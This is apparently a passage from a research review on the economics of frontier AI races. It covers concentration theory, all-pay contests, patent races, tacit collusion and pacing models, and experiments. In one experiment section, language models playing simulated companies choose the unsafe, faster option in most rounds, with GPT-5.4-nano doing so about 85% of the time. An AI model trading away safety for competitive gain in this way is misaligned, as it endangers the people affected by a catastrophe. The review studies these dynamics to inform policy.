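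| **1,000** | 31 | 3 | 311 |
| **10,000** | 100 | 3 | 3,111 |

When spending is this effective, a larger prize makes three labs spend more but doesn't attract a fourth. A subsidy or tax cut that raised the value of winning would have the same effect.

Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz found much the same thing in 1980 for firms that do research to cut their production costs. In one version of their model, where buyers spend a fixed total and 1 percent more research cuts the cost of each unit by 0.4 percent, a market of any size has room for three firms. Sheldon explains that conditions in the model such as demand and the technology of research determine both how concentrated the industry is and how much research it does.

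Studies of other industries provide some evidence for Sutton's theory. Ellickson (2007), in *Does Sutton apply to supermarkets?*, studied 51 regional markets in which supermarket chains compete by investing in distribution systems that let them stock more kinds of goods. Between four and six chains took most of the sales in each market, regardless of its size. Sheldon proposes that the theory also explains the crop biotechnology industry, where research spending averaged 71 percent of sales in the late 1990s and six firms came to run more than 80 percent of US field trials. The parallel is suggestive, but Sheldon doesn't test the theory against alternatives, such as firms merging for other reasons.

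Sutton's theory gives a lower limit on how concentrated an industry must be, so it can explain why there aren't thirty frontier labs, but not why there would be three rather than one.

### Natural oligopoly

*Natural Oligopolies* (Shaked and Sutton, 1983) shows that price competition can limit the number of firms even when entry costs almost nothing. In its model, products differ only in quality. Buyers agree on which is best, but richer buyers will pay more for quality. If a better product costs hardly any more to supply than a worse one, everyone would choose the better one if both were sold at cost. Competition among the best products then pushes their prices so low that nobody will buy a worse product at a price that covers its cost.

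In the simplest case, serving an extra customer costs nothing and buyers' incomes range evenly from 30 to 100. When each firm sets its most profitable price, the best product attracts at least every buyer with an income above 50, and the second-best attracts at least every remaining buyer with an income above 25. Since nobody earns less than 30, a third product would have no customers. It would still have none if a million more buyers with incomes in the same range joined the market.

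The cap holds only if buyers are fairly similar. *Natural Oligopoly with an Unlimited Number of Firms* describes a case where buyers differ so much in what they will pay that a larger market attracts more firms. The cap can also disappear if better products cost much more to supply, because some buyers would then choose a worse product even if everything were sold at cost.

### Whether training compute fits the theory

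Training compute is an example of an endogenous sunk cost, because a lab chooses how much to use and can't recover the money afterward. Using more generally produces a better model, and Korinek and Vipra note that scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with training compute, reduce labs' uncertainty about how much to invest. Larger expected profits from AI should therefore lead to larger training runs, not just more labs. How few labs this leaves depends on how strongly spending affects the odds of winning. The contest above assumes a power of 1.4 for this effect, but nobody has measured the actual value for AI.

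The frontier supports only a few developers, but the AI market as a whole can support many, so natural oligopoly describes it less well. Running a model is cheap compared with training one, but the most capable models can cost far more to run than small ones, and many customers don't need them. Korinek and Vipra count more than a hundred notable language models released between early 2023 and late 2024, including some small enough to run on a laptop or phone. Developers behind the frontier don't determine how fast it advances, but they are the most likely to enter it if the leaders slow down.

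### Contests in which the losers also pay

A race to build AGI is more like an all-pay contest, where everyone pays and only the winner gets the prize, than an ordinary auction, where only the winner pays. A weak contestant therefore has good reason to stay out. In the harshest version of the contest, the highest spender is certain to win. If winning is worth 100 to one lab, 60 to another and 50 to a third, the third never enters. The second spends nothing 40 percent of the time, and otherwise spends something in the hope that the first has held back.

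In 2020, Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri modeled the race to AGI as an all-pay contest. More research raises a team's chance of winning, but every team may fail. Each team tries to maximize its chance of winning, provided it doesn't expect to lose money. They find that only the team with the best combination of technology and costs takes part, unless several are exactly tied for best.

For example, suppose the prize is worth 100 and a team's chance of winning is 0.8 times its own research divided by the total research plus 20. The 20 represents the difficulty of the problem. Team A pays 1 for each unit of research and team B pays 1.25. As total research rises, each unit gives a smaller chance of winning, so team A breaks even when the total reaches 60 and team B when it reaches 44. Because team A cares about winning, not profit, it does all 60 units. Team B would lose money on any research it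 added, so it stays out.

This result depends heavily on what the teams want:

| What the teams want | Research by A | Research by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both want to win without a loss** | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| **A wants profit, B wants to win without a loss** | 13 | 31 | 44 |
| **Both want profit** | 19 | 11 | 30 |

Naudé and Dimitri find that the weaker team can enter when the stronger team seeks profit. The last row applies their formula to two profit-seekers, and again both take part. So even though teams pay whether or not they win, this contest is left with a single team only if the strongest team is willing to give up its profit for a better chance of winning. That is plausible for AI labs, since several of them describe their purpose as a mission. Korinek and Vipra judge from OpenAI's ownership structure in 2024 that the company was not acting solely to maximise profit.

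Naudé and Dimitri conclude that AGI is so hard to build that few teams will ever compete, and that this makes controlling it less daunting. They rely on the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that fewer teams usually means less danger. But in the example, a single team does twice as much research as two profit-seeking teams combined, and its rival stays out because the leader puts in so much effort. If that effort goes into speed, a small field is a poor sign of safety.

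One of Naudé and Dimitri's proposals is to tax the winner more heavily the less safe its AGI is. In the example, a tax of 75 percent would reduce team A's break-even point from 60 units to zero, so nobody would race to build an unsafe system. The government would have to be able to measure safety and to collect the tax from a company that had just built an unsafe AGI. Naudé and Dimitri warn that companies could move to tax havens unless countries coordinated.

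### What patent races add

In Glenn Loury's 1979 model of a patent race, each firm commits a sum to research at the start. A firm that commits more can expect to make the discovery sooner, and the first to make it takes the whole prize. With more rivals, each firm invests less, but the discovery still tends to come sooner because more firms are looking for it. If entry is unrestricted, more firms join than is best for society, because each entrant counts its whole chance of winning as a gain, although much of that chance comes at its rivals' expense.

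In Tom Lee and Louis Wilde's 1980 model, each firm spends on research at a higher rate as rivals join. This reverses an earlier result, which assumed that firms commit a sum in advance. Lee and Wilde changed only that assumption, so that firms pay for research for as long as the race lasts. With more rivals the race will probably end sooner, so each firm expects to keep up a high rate of spending for less time.

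AI labs pay in both ways. A data centre is mostly an upfront commitment, while salaries and rented chips are running costs. Applying the two models to AI therefore doesn't settle their disagreement, and a lab might respond to a new rival by building fewer data centres but working its researchers harder. Fudenberg and Koh observe that in both models each firm makes a single investment choice, so it can't respond to what it sees rivals doing. Neither model includes a shared catastrophe, which would be a further reason to think free entry brings in too many racers.

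### What changes when entry closes

When newcomers can't afford to join the race, there are fewer labs, so each bears more of any fixed danger they share. This favours restraint, as in Gan's model. But competition for the prize can encourage labs to race harder. In the earlier table, each lab spends more on racing when there are fewer of them.

The remaining labs also know one another and compete repeatedly. This favours restraint, because a lab that speeds up now will face the same rivals later. *Underinvestment and Market Structure* (1998) examines firms whose research or advertising gives them a lasting advantage. Such firms can still all hold back, because each knows the others will escalate if it spends more. Whether a few AI labs could sustain this restraint depends partly on how quickly they could detect a breach.

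Closed entry also protects labs that slow down from being overtaken by a newcomer. Keeping newcomers out takes a higher entry cost when labs slow down than when they race, because heavy spending by existing labs itself deters entry. In the contest with a prize of 100, three labs that race normally spend 22 each, and a newcomer could expect to make only about 3 before paying the entry cost. An entry cost of 10 would keep it out. If the three labs cut their spending to 5 each, a newcomer could expect to make about 37, so only an entry cost above 37 would deter it, unless the three would speed up again when it arrived.

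Each lab also has more at stake when there are fewer labs. If the number of equally matched labs falls from ten to three or two, each lab's chance of winning rises from one in ten to one in three or one in two. This favours speed if most of the value goes to the winner. But if each lab has a profitable business that it will keep whoever wins, it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which favours caution.

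Finally, the surviving labs gain by keeping others out. With a prize of 100, a fourth lab would reduce the profit of each of the other three, before entry costs, from 11 to 6, so each would be willing to pay almost 5 to prevent that. One method is to deny newcomers funding. Korinek and Vipra report that in October 2024 OpenAI insisted that its new investors not fund its rivals. Another is to keep prices too low for a newcomer to recover its entry cost.

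A lab may discourage newcomers by spending more on capability, which intensifies the race, or by lobbying for demanding safety tests, which could make every lab more careful. Sheldon explains that when genetically modified crops were regulated, large firms had an advantage because they knew the approval process. That advantage would fade, but the cost of approval would go on limiting the number of firms. Established labs may therefore support a safety rule for selfish reasons, even if the rule is a good one.

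### What could keep entry open

High entry costs don't keep out newcomers who are able and willing to pay them. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its model ranked among the top three, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter. Naudé and Dimitri were right to expect a small group of leading labs, but its members changed. They had pointed to Amazon, IBM and Google as the firms that dominated American patent applications in machine learning, and of these only Google was among the four top-ranked labs in November 2024.

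Copying makes entry cheaper because a newcomer can learn from the leaders' published methods, hire their staff or build on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But copying also reduces what the leaders can earn. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), open models push prices down towards running costs while training remains enormously expensive, so spending on training brings no lasting advantage. If copying reduced the entry cost from 25 to 10 and the prize from 100 to 40, there would still be two labs. Copying also tends to bring a firm close to the frontier without putting it in the lead, which may not be enough to win the prize in a winner-takes-all race.

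Spillovers, meaning findings that leak to rivals, can make even established firms less willing to hold back research. In *Underinvestment and Market Structure*, firms cannot sustain an agreement to hold back if spillovers are strong and patents are weak, so weaker patent protection can lead to more research. In Gan's model, by contrast, complete and immediate publication ends the race.

Sunk costs can also keep firms in an industry. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* compares 31 chemical products and finds that, for a given market size and entry cost, products with a higher ratio of sunk to variable costs had more producers. A firm that can't sell its plant may as well keep using it. A struggling lab might likewise keep selling access to its existing models, though it would have less reason to pay for the next training run.

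Some competitors don't need to make a profit from AI. Meta could give its models away because it earned its money from advertising. A government might fund a lab for national security even if the commercial returns were poor. If it paid 15 of an entry cost of 25, three labs could enter instead of two. Governments already subsidise chipmaking, which could make compute cheaper for everyone. Korinek and Vipra put the American programme at more than $50 billion, the European one at €43 billion and China's latest fund at $47.5 billion.

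Money may matter less if AI speeds up AI research. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the lab with the best internal models improves them fastest and pulls further ahead. A latecomer could then match the leader's spending and still fall behind. The loop would weaken if further progress got harder quickly enough, or if the leader had to share its tools.

*Neural Network Effects*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's work for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, recommends publicly funded compute and open models to stop a few companies from accumulating too much power, but accepts that safety may require some central control. These aims conflict most directly at the frontier, where helping a new lab enter adds another competitor to the race. Public compute for universities and smaller companies could spread the benefits of AI more widely without adding a competitor,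 as long as there was too little of it to train a frontier model.

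## Whether a few labs can sustain restraint

Labs that expect to face the same rivals for years can punish one another for speeding up. Economists have studied this kind of deterrence mainly in price cartels, where firms keep prices high because each expects a price war if it undercuts the others. Antitrust law usually forbids explicit agreements to do this, so much of the theory concerns tacit collusion, in which firms reach the same result without an agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, finds that collusion is harder with more firms, but this does not always hold in a race.

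### How the number of players changes the threat

Suppose the labs follow the grim trigger strategy from RAND's repeated game, in which a single breach makes all of them speed up for good. The threat deters a breach only if labs care enough about later rounds. If they weight the next round at 0.8, a payoff of 10 in that round is worth 8 to them now. The weight is lower if labs are impatient, rounds are long, or the race may end before the next round.

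A lab that breaks the truce gets T once and P in every later round, instead of R throughout. Restraint can last if the weight is at least

(T − R)/(T − P).

In a cartel of n equal firms selling the same product, each firm earns 1/n of the monopoly profit by cooperating. A firm that slightly undercuts the others can take the whole profit for one round, but the price war that follows leaves every firm with no profit. The required weight on future profits is therefore 1 − 1/n.

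In the five-lab example from the opening section, a lab that speeds up gains g = 3 and imposes a harm of h = 1 on every lab. Mutual restraint gives 0, a lone speeder gets 2, and if all n labs speed up each gets 3 − n. The required weight is 2/(n − 1), or in general (g − h)/[(n − 1)h]. The opening section also considered a version in which each speeding lab does a total harm of 5, split evenly among the labs. The three cases compare as follows:

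| Number of players | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Price cartel** | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| **Race, harm of 1 to every lab** | No dilemma | No dilemma | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| **Race, total harm of 5 split among the labs** | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

When a firm joins a cartel, each member's share shrinks, so each has more business to take from the others and less to lose in a price war. Labs may differ. If each lab that speeds up harms every lab by 1, a lab gains 2 by speeding up however many labs there are, but when all speed up, each ends up with −1 if there are four labs and −7 if there are ten. The threat of everyone speeding up therefore becomes a stronger deterrent as labs join. If each lab that speeds up instead does a fixed total amount of harm, split among all the labs, each ends up with −2 when all speed up, regardless of their number.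 The temptation to speed up grows as labs join, because each bears less of the harm it does, so more labs make restraint harder, as in a cartel.

*Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) draws a similar distinction for games played once. Larger groups cooperate less when the cost and benefit of cooperation stay the same, but may cooperate more when the benefit grows with the group.

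All these figures apply to restraint sustained by a threat. When a lab decides on its own whether to slow down, extra rivals raise the threshold for doing so in Gan's main case. A low required weight also doesn't mean that labs will hold back, because speeding up in every round is another equilibrium of the repeated game. As Ivaldi and colleagues point out, theory can't predict which equilibrium an industry will reach.

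### Slow detection and false alarms

A round lasts as long as rivals take to notice a breach and respond. Suppose each month of waiting cuts a payoff's value to a lab by 5 percent, including the chance that the race ends in the meantime. If rivals respond after six months, the weight on the next round is 0.74, which is enough to sustain restraint among four labs in the race with a harm of 1 to every lab. If they take a year, the weight falls to 0.54, which is too low for four labs but still enough for five.

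Labs may also suspect a breach where there was none. Ivaldi and colleagues describe two firms that can see only their own sales in a market where demand sometimes vanishes. A firm that sells nothing can't tell whether demand vanished or its rival undercut it. It must start a price war anyway, because otherwise its rival could cheat and blame bad luck. If demand vanishes in a quarter of the rounds, the weight firms must put on future profits to keep prices high rises from 0.50 to 0.67, as much as if a third firm had joined. If demand vanishes more than half the time, no weight is high enough. A lab faces the same difficulty when a rival suddenly releases a much better model, because the rival may have broken the truce or found a better algorithm.

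Ivaldi and colleagues consider collusion on research and development "very unlikely", because research is hard to monitor, takes a long time and has uncertain results. These problems apply to AI. But a race between AI labs could cause a catastrophe that ruins them all, which isn't a risk when firms in ordinary industries compete in research. AI labs could also invite an outside inspector, which illegal price-fixing cartels can't do, and they might find it easier to monitor one another's chips than one another's ideas.

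Cartels have done better than a simple story about cheating would suggest. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed many studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and some lasted for decades. Cheating only occasionally caused them to fail. New entrants and disagreements over terms were the most frequent causes. Successful cartels invested in monitoring, for example by selling through a joint agency or reporting regularly to a third party, rather than relying on price wars alone.

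Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that international cartels were more likely to break up if they retaliated against suspected cheats. Cartels that had a plan for changes in demand were more likely to survive. Retaliation may be a symptom of trouble as well as a cause, and cartels that prosecutors caught may differ from those that escaped. Still, a truce among labs that relied only on the threat of renewed racing would resemble the less durable cartels. Labs would probably also need a procedure for handling surprises, such as a jump in one lab's capability.

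### Bargaining and unequal labs

The required weights also apply only if the players have already agreed on what restraint means. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of firms that want to avoid upsetting their competitors. The firms may all understand that they shouldn't cut prices but not know whether a better product counts as an attack. Labs would have to agree on whether a limit covered only large training runs, or also research on algorithms and the use of AI to speed up their own work.

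It seems obvious that restraint is easier to sustain with fewer parties, although Ivaldi and colleagues note that economists have done little research on this. An organisation can partly make up for large numbers. In their 2006 review, Levenstein and Suslow found many successful cartels in industries with many firms, but these almost always relied on an industry association. If every lab inspected every other, five labs would need ten pairwise arrangements and ten labs would need 45. With a single inspector, each lab would need only one arrangement.

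Inequality weakens a cartel because a strong firm has less to fear from a price war and may gain more by starting one. In an example with two firms of limited capacity, the weight they must put on the next round to sustain cooperation rises from 0.50 to 0.67 if one firm has half the capacity of the other. A cartel can sometimes keep a difficult member by giving it a larger share of the market. Suppose two of three firms put a weight of 0.8 on the next round. Each will cooperate if it gets 20 percent of the market, which leaves 60 percent for the third firm. The third will then cooperate if its weight is at least 0.4, instead of the 0.67 it would need with an equal share. Labs could similarly offer an impatient rival a larger allowance of compute for capability research, but the others might refuse because this would help the rival win the race.

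In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, inequality made restraint easier, because a front-runner that feared a catastrophe would pause even if no one deterred it. In a cartel, weaker firms have to deter the strong one. A clear leader may therefore make restraint easier when it depends on fear of a catastrophe, but harder when it depends on the threat of retaliation.

An agreement can survive even if some labs refuse to join. Suppose one lab in the five-lab race with a harm of 1 to every lab always speeds up. The other four get −1 each by holding back, which is better than the −2 they would get if everyone raced. They can sustain this if the weight they place on future payoffs is at least 0.67, compared with 0.50 when all five labs take part. If two labs refuse, the remaining three get −2 whether they all hold back or all race, so they gain nothing from an agreement. A single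 refuser gets 2 in every round while the other four hold back. Each lab would therefore prefer to be the one that refuses, and greater patience doesn't determine which lab that will be.

### Pacing behind a safety threshold

These games start over each round, but a lab that cheats can keep the capability it gained. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that accumulate progress and can each change speed at any time. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises over time, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. Even if the firms pause, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up with the existing technology.

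A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks, by less, as its rival's capability grows. Suppose that at full speed a firm raises its own profit by 10 percent a month and lowers its rival's by 5 percent, and that the threshold advances at half of full speed. Firms that pace themselves advance with the threshold. If only one firm raced, its monthly profit growth would rise by 5 percentage points. If both raced, each firm's growth would rise by only 2.5 points, because each would take some profit from the other.

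Fudenberg and Koh compare these gains with the risk of racing, which they express as a constant rate of disaster that would be equally costly to the firms. They examine two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing, and find three regions:

| Monthly risk from racing | What can be an equilibrium | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 2.5%** | Racing only | Both firms do better if both race than if both pace |
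| **2.5% to 5%** | Racing or pacing | Both prefer to pace together, but racing is the best reply to a rival that always races |
| **Above 5%** | Pacing only | A firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does |

The lowest region is like a Deadlock. In the middle region, the firms would be in a prisoner's dilemma if they could not respond to each other, because one firm would gain 5 points by racing alone but both would lose by racing together. Their ability to respond makes pacing possible, since neither firm wants to depart from the pace if the other will then race forever. This requires no minimum weight on the future, because the rival responds at once, before the departing firm can profit. The firms may still end up racing if each expects the other to do so.

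Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If the threshold advanced at 80 percent of full speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 1 and 2 percent. A monthly risk of 3 percent would then rule out permanent racing.

Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up. This adds no danger, since only the leader's capability determines the risk. The leader pauses if it is above the threshold and moves along with the threshold if it is on it. Once the firms are level, both pause until safety catches up, and then both move at its speed.

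The leader gives up its advantage in exchange for a safe future in which both firms pace. It may race a little further before pausing, to keep some of its lead for longer. It won't pause if the threshold is too far behind, because pausing would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to danger for too long. Pacing therefore has to start before capability gets far ahead of safety.

The leader's sacrifice is worthwhile only if the follower then stops racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the follower never slows down, and a leader that paces until the follower catches up gets about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced. This small loss is enough to sustain a race that leaves both firms worse off than if both had paced.

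Fudenberg and Koh do not model a third firm, and the effect of adding one to the example would depend on how much profit it took from its rivals. If it took another 5 percent a month from each, racing together would no longer raise anyone's profit, and even a slight danger would make pacing together the better choice. If a firm's two rivals together still took only 5 percent, the lower cutoff would not change. In both cases, a firm that cheated could take profit from two rivals until they noticed.

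### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

Labs use their newest models internally before releasing them. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh assume a fixed lag before a rival can see a new capability, during which the capability produces neither profit nor danger. Take the same example, with a monthly disaster risk of 3 percent, and suppose firms discount future profits by 6 percent a month. Pacing together is then worth 28.6 months of current profit to each firm. Their formula gives these values for a firm that secretly starts racing while its rival paces:

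| Lag before the rival finds out | None | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Value of cheating, in months of current profit** | 25.0 | 26.8 | 28.6 | 31.9 |

Pacing can last only if firms detect cheating in less than about six months. With a longer lag, a cheat builds up such a lead that the threat of a race no longer deters it. Once its rival finds out, the rival can match its speed but can never catch up, because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

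The longest lag that pacing can survive increases with the monthly risk. At a risk of 4 percent it is about 22 months, and at 5 percent or more, pacing can survive any lag. Below 2.5 percent, pacing fails even with the shortest lag, because the firms would rather all race than all pace themselves.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs commit to revealing internal progress before deployment, for example to an outside evaluator such as the research organisation METR. The firms in their pacing model start level and know it. Later information reveals whether one of them has broken the truce, and expecting to be seen discourages cheating. This seems to conflict with the older finding by Armstrong and colleagues that a race can be more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities. But teams in that model choose their precautions only once, so information can't help them respond to a breach.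 It only shows them how close the race is, and a close race tempts them to cut corners.

A single evaluation could both expose a breach and show a lab that it was almost level with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a competitor that learns it is far behind may give up the race, so information about strength doesn't always increase danger. An inspector could expose breaches while revealing less about strength by reporting only whether each lab was within an agreed limit. Labs at the same limit would still know that they were close.

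In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can stop for good but never restart, in a race where the danger ends when all have stopped. If firms see every stop immediately, they stop at or before a point where even the last one would rather not continue alone. This argument works for any number of firms, because each one that stops knows the others will see it. With two firms and a delay before each sees the other stop, each would rather stop second, so they continue past that point. The overshoot is roughly proportional to the delay when the delay is short, and if the delay is long enough, they may race until disaster strikes.

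The paper then supposes that some rivals would never stop. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 times the average wait for disaster to arrive, both willing firms can stop immediately, because waiting for confirmation is too dangerous. If the news arrives somewhat faster, each would rather wait to see the other stop, so neither does. Once the delay falls below about 0.6 times the average wait for disaster, stopping first can be worthwhile again, because a willing rival will soon follow. Better monitoring could therefore remove a chance of cooperation unless the improvement is large.

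### Laggards and newcomers

When leading labs slow down, the labs behind them get closer. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, this does no harm because the only follower joins in pacing once it catches up. If there were several followers, each would have to start pacing when it caught up. A lab that refused could take the lead, and the others would have to choose between letting it stay ahead and racing again.

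The prospect of entry can weaken an agreement before anyone enters. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two colluding firms that face some chance in every round that a newcomer will force prices down to cost. This threat doesn't change what a firm can gain by cheating today, but it reduces the future profits that the firm would lose in a price war. If the chance of entry is 50 percent, the weight firms must place on future profits to sustain collusion rises from 0.50 to 0.67, and it approaches 1 as entry becomes certain. The threat of an outside innovator making both firms obsolete has a similar effect. A 25 percent chance in each round also raises the required weight to 0.67, and a chance of 50 percent or more makes collusion impossible.

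Labs that expected a newcomer to overtake them within a year or two would likewise gain little from keeping a truce. In the same review, Levenstein and Suslow found that entry becomes more likely the longer a cartel lasts, because outsiders have more time to respond to its high prices. A long slowdown at the frontier would give other labs more time to raise money, buy chips and learn from published work.

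High entry costs can keep newcomers out, but labs that slow down need higher costs to deter entry than labs that race, as the contest in the previous section showed. Labs that slow down could keep enough spare compute to speed up again if an outsider passed them. This threat might discourage an outsider that worried about disaster, but carrying it out would restart the race.

The alternative is a common rule that would bind every lab that reached a certain level of capability, including labs founded after it took effect. Labs below that level could keep competing and catching up, as the follower does in the pacing model. Leaders would then have less reason to fear that a newcomer would exploit their restraint. The rule would still need enforcement in every country where a lab could reach the frontier. If compliance were expensive, the rule could also protect the profits of established labs,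 as critics of the 2026 pacing proposals feared government intervention would.

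## Experiments with people, language models and war games

The thresholds for sustaining restraint show when labs could hold back, and experiments can help determine whether they would. The few experiments built around an AI race provide little evidence on how the number of players matters. Most of that evidence comes from experiments on markets and group cooperation.

### People in a two-player race

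For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han paired strangers online and had each play a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Unsafe was faster and also earned more points in that round:

| Points for this player | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **This player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
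| **This player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Races lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The prize for finishing first was 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split it. A player who won or tied could then lose everything. The risk of this rose in proportion to that player's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the treatment.

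A single round is a Deadlock, because both players earn more when both choose Unsafe than when both choose Safe. The setback risk can change this over a whole race. If each player had to pick one action and stick to it, a nine-round race would be worth this many points on average:

| Maximum setback risk | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both always Safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Always Unsafe against a Safe rival** | 109 | 49 | 12 |
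| **Always Safe against an Unsafe rival** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Both always Unsafe** | 61 | 27 | 7 |

The race is still a Deadlock at a maximum risk of 10 percent, but it is a coordination game at 60 and 90 percent. In the experiment, though, players could change their choice between rounds, which makes mutual safety fragile. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the race by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds carries only a 10 percent risk, and it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

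Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by their choices among gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people, starting from the second round. People chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent.

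The researchers added the 10 percent treatment after seeing that people were not behaving as the model predicted. Unsafe play was higher there, at 64 percent, but more than two-thirds of the people in that treatment were South African, compared with fewer than a quarter in the 60 percent treatment. In a regression that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, unsafe play did not differ significantly between the treatments.

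The findings that gave the paper its title are exploratory: the researchers looked for them after their registered predictions had failed. One is that people tended to follow their rivals. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. The link was weaker, and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057), in the registered analysis of risk attitudes, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout. That adjustment may also hide some genuine imitation, since two players who copy each other end up with similar habits.

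The evidence that players take more risks when they fall behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. The experiment therefore gives only modest support to the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues, in which weaker competitors take fewer precautions.

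Domingos and Han also compared their results with an evolutionary model in which players copy successful strategies. With its main settings, the model predicts almost constant Unsafe play at maximum risks of 10 and 60 percent and almost none at 90 percent, but people showed no such drop. The model came close to the data only when they assumed that players respond weakly to payoffs and often try strategies at random.

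Part of the predicted drop comes from a rule that exempts the loser of the race from setbacks. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who starts with Safe and then copies an always-Unsafe rival finishes half a step behind and keeps about 17 points. Choosing Unsafe from the start would lead to a tie worth only 7 points. In a real AI race, a lab that came second would have no such protection from a catastrophe caused by the winner.

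Every participant had exactly one rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition itself makes people less careful, or whether a second rival would make them even less careful.

### Language models in larger races

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game with two to five companies. They first tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, could follow the game, using 685 of its answers. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time, and correctly calculated expected payoffs only 17 percent.

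The model's choices also depended on how the researchers presented the game, even though the rules stayed the same. When they gave it a card listing the immediate consequences of each action, Unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 percent, although the margins of error overlap. In another test, they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and set the game in several stories. Changing the story altered the rate of Unsafe play by as much as 34 percentage points when P stood for Safe, but made no difference when Q did.

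For races with more than two companies, Pham and colleagues used two OpenAI models, and every company in a race was a copy of the same model. These are the shares of Unsafe choices across 180 races:

| Companies in the race | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Unsafe play doesn't rise or fall steadily with the number of companies, and the choice of model matters far more. The differences between columns are hard to interpret because adding companies also changes the payoffs and lengthens the instructions. The companies share a market worth 4 points per round, and choosing Safe takes 1 point off a company's share. If all of them choose Safe, each earns 0.33 points per round in a race of three, nothing in a race of four, and loses 0.2 in a race of five. Each combination of model, group size and risk level also had only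 ten races. No matching two-company races were run with this setup, so the table can't show what happens when a third competitor joins.

These results can't replace experiments with people. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54 percent of the time in the first five rounds of two-player races, close to the human figure of 56 percent. But a rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, and it predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices poorly. People also played in more varied ways. Of the eleven patterns of play that the researchers identified in two-player races, people produced all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

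Changing the short description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the language model. People's own attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played.

Only the Qwen model took the comprehension test, so it is unclear how well the OpenAI models understood the larger races. A stronger model would probably keep better track of the score. It would still be a poor substitute for a company, whose managers have something to lose and whose decisions depend on investors, customers, employees and governments.

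### War games about advanced AI

War games let players negotiate, deceive one another and invent their own moves. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game *Intelligence Rising*, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Each session usually had 8 to 12 players, divided into teams. Typically, two teams played the governments of the United States and China, and two played technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.

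Each turn represents about two years. A team divides its research capacity among projects on a chart of possible technologies and takes up to two other actions, which it can invent. It might poach researchers, propose a treaty or launch a cyberattack, and it can keep its actions secret. The facilitator, who runs the game, decides what happens. The most advanced technology on the chart is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys this AI, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe, and the odds depend on earlier safety work.

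When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They urged governments to take safety seriously but often put off their own safety work until the end. Teams split into national blocs, and spying was common. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leading bloc to stop it from deploying. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and one failure was enough for a bad ending.

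Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and when they did, at least one of them usually broke the agreement. In almost every game, facilitators offered the deploying team a chance to wait because of safety concerns. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team took it, even though many players knew a lot about AI risk.

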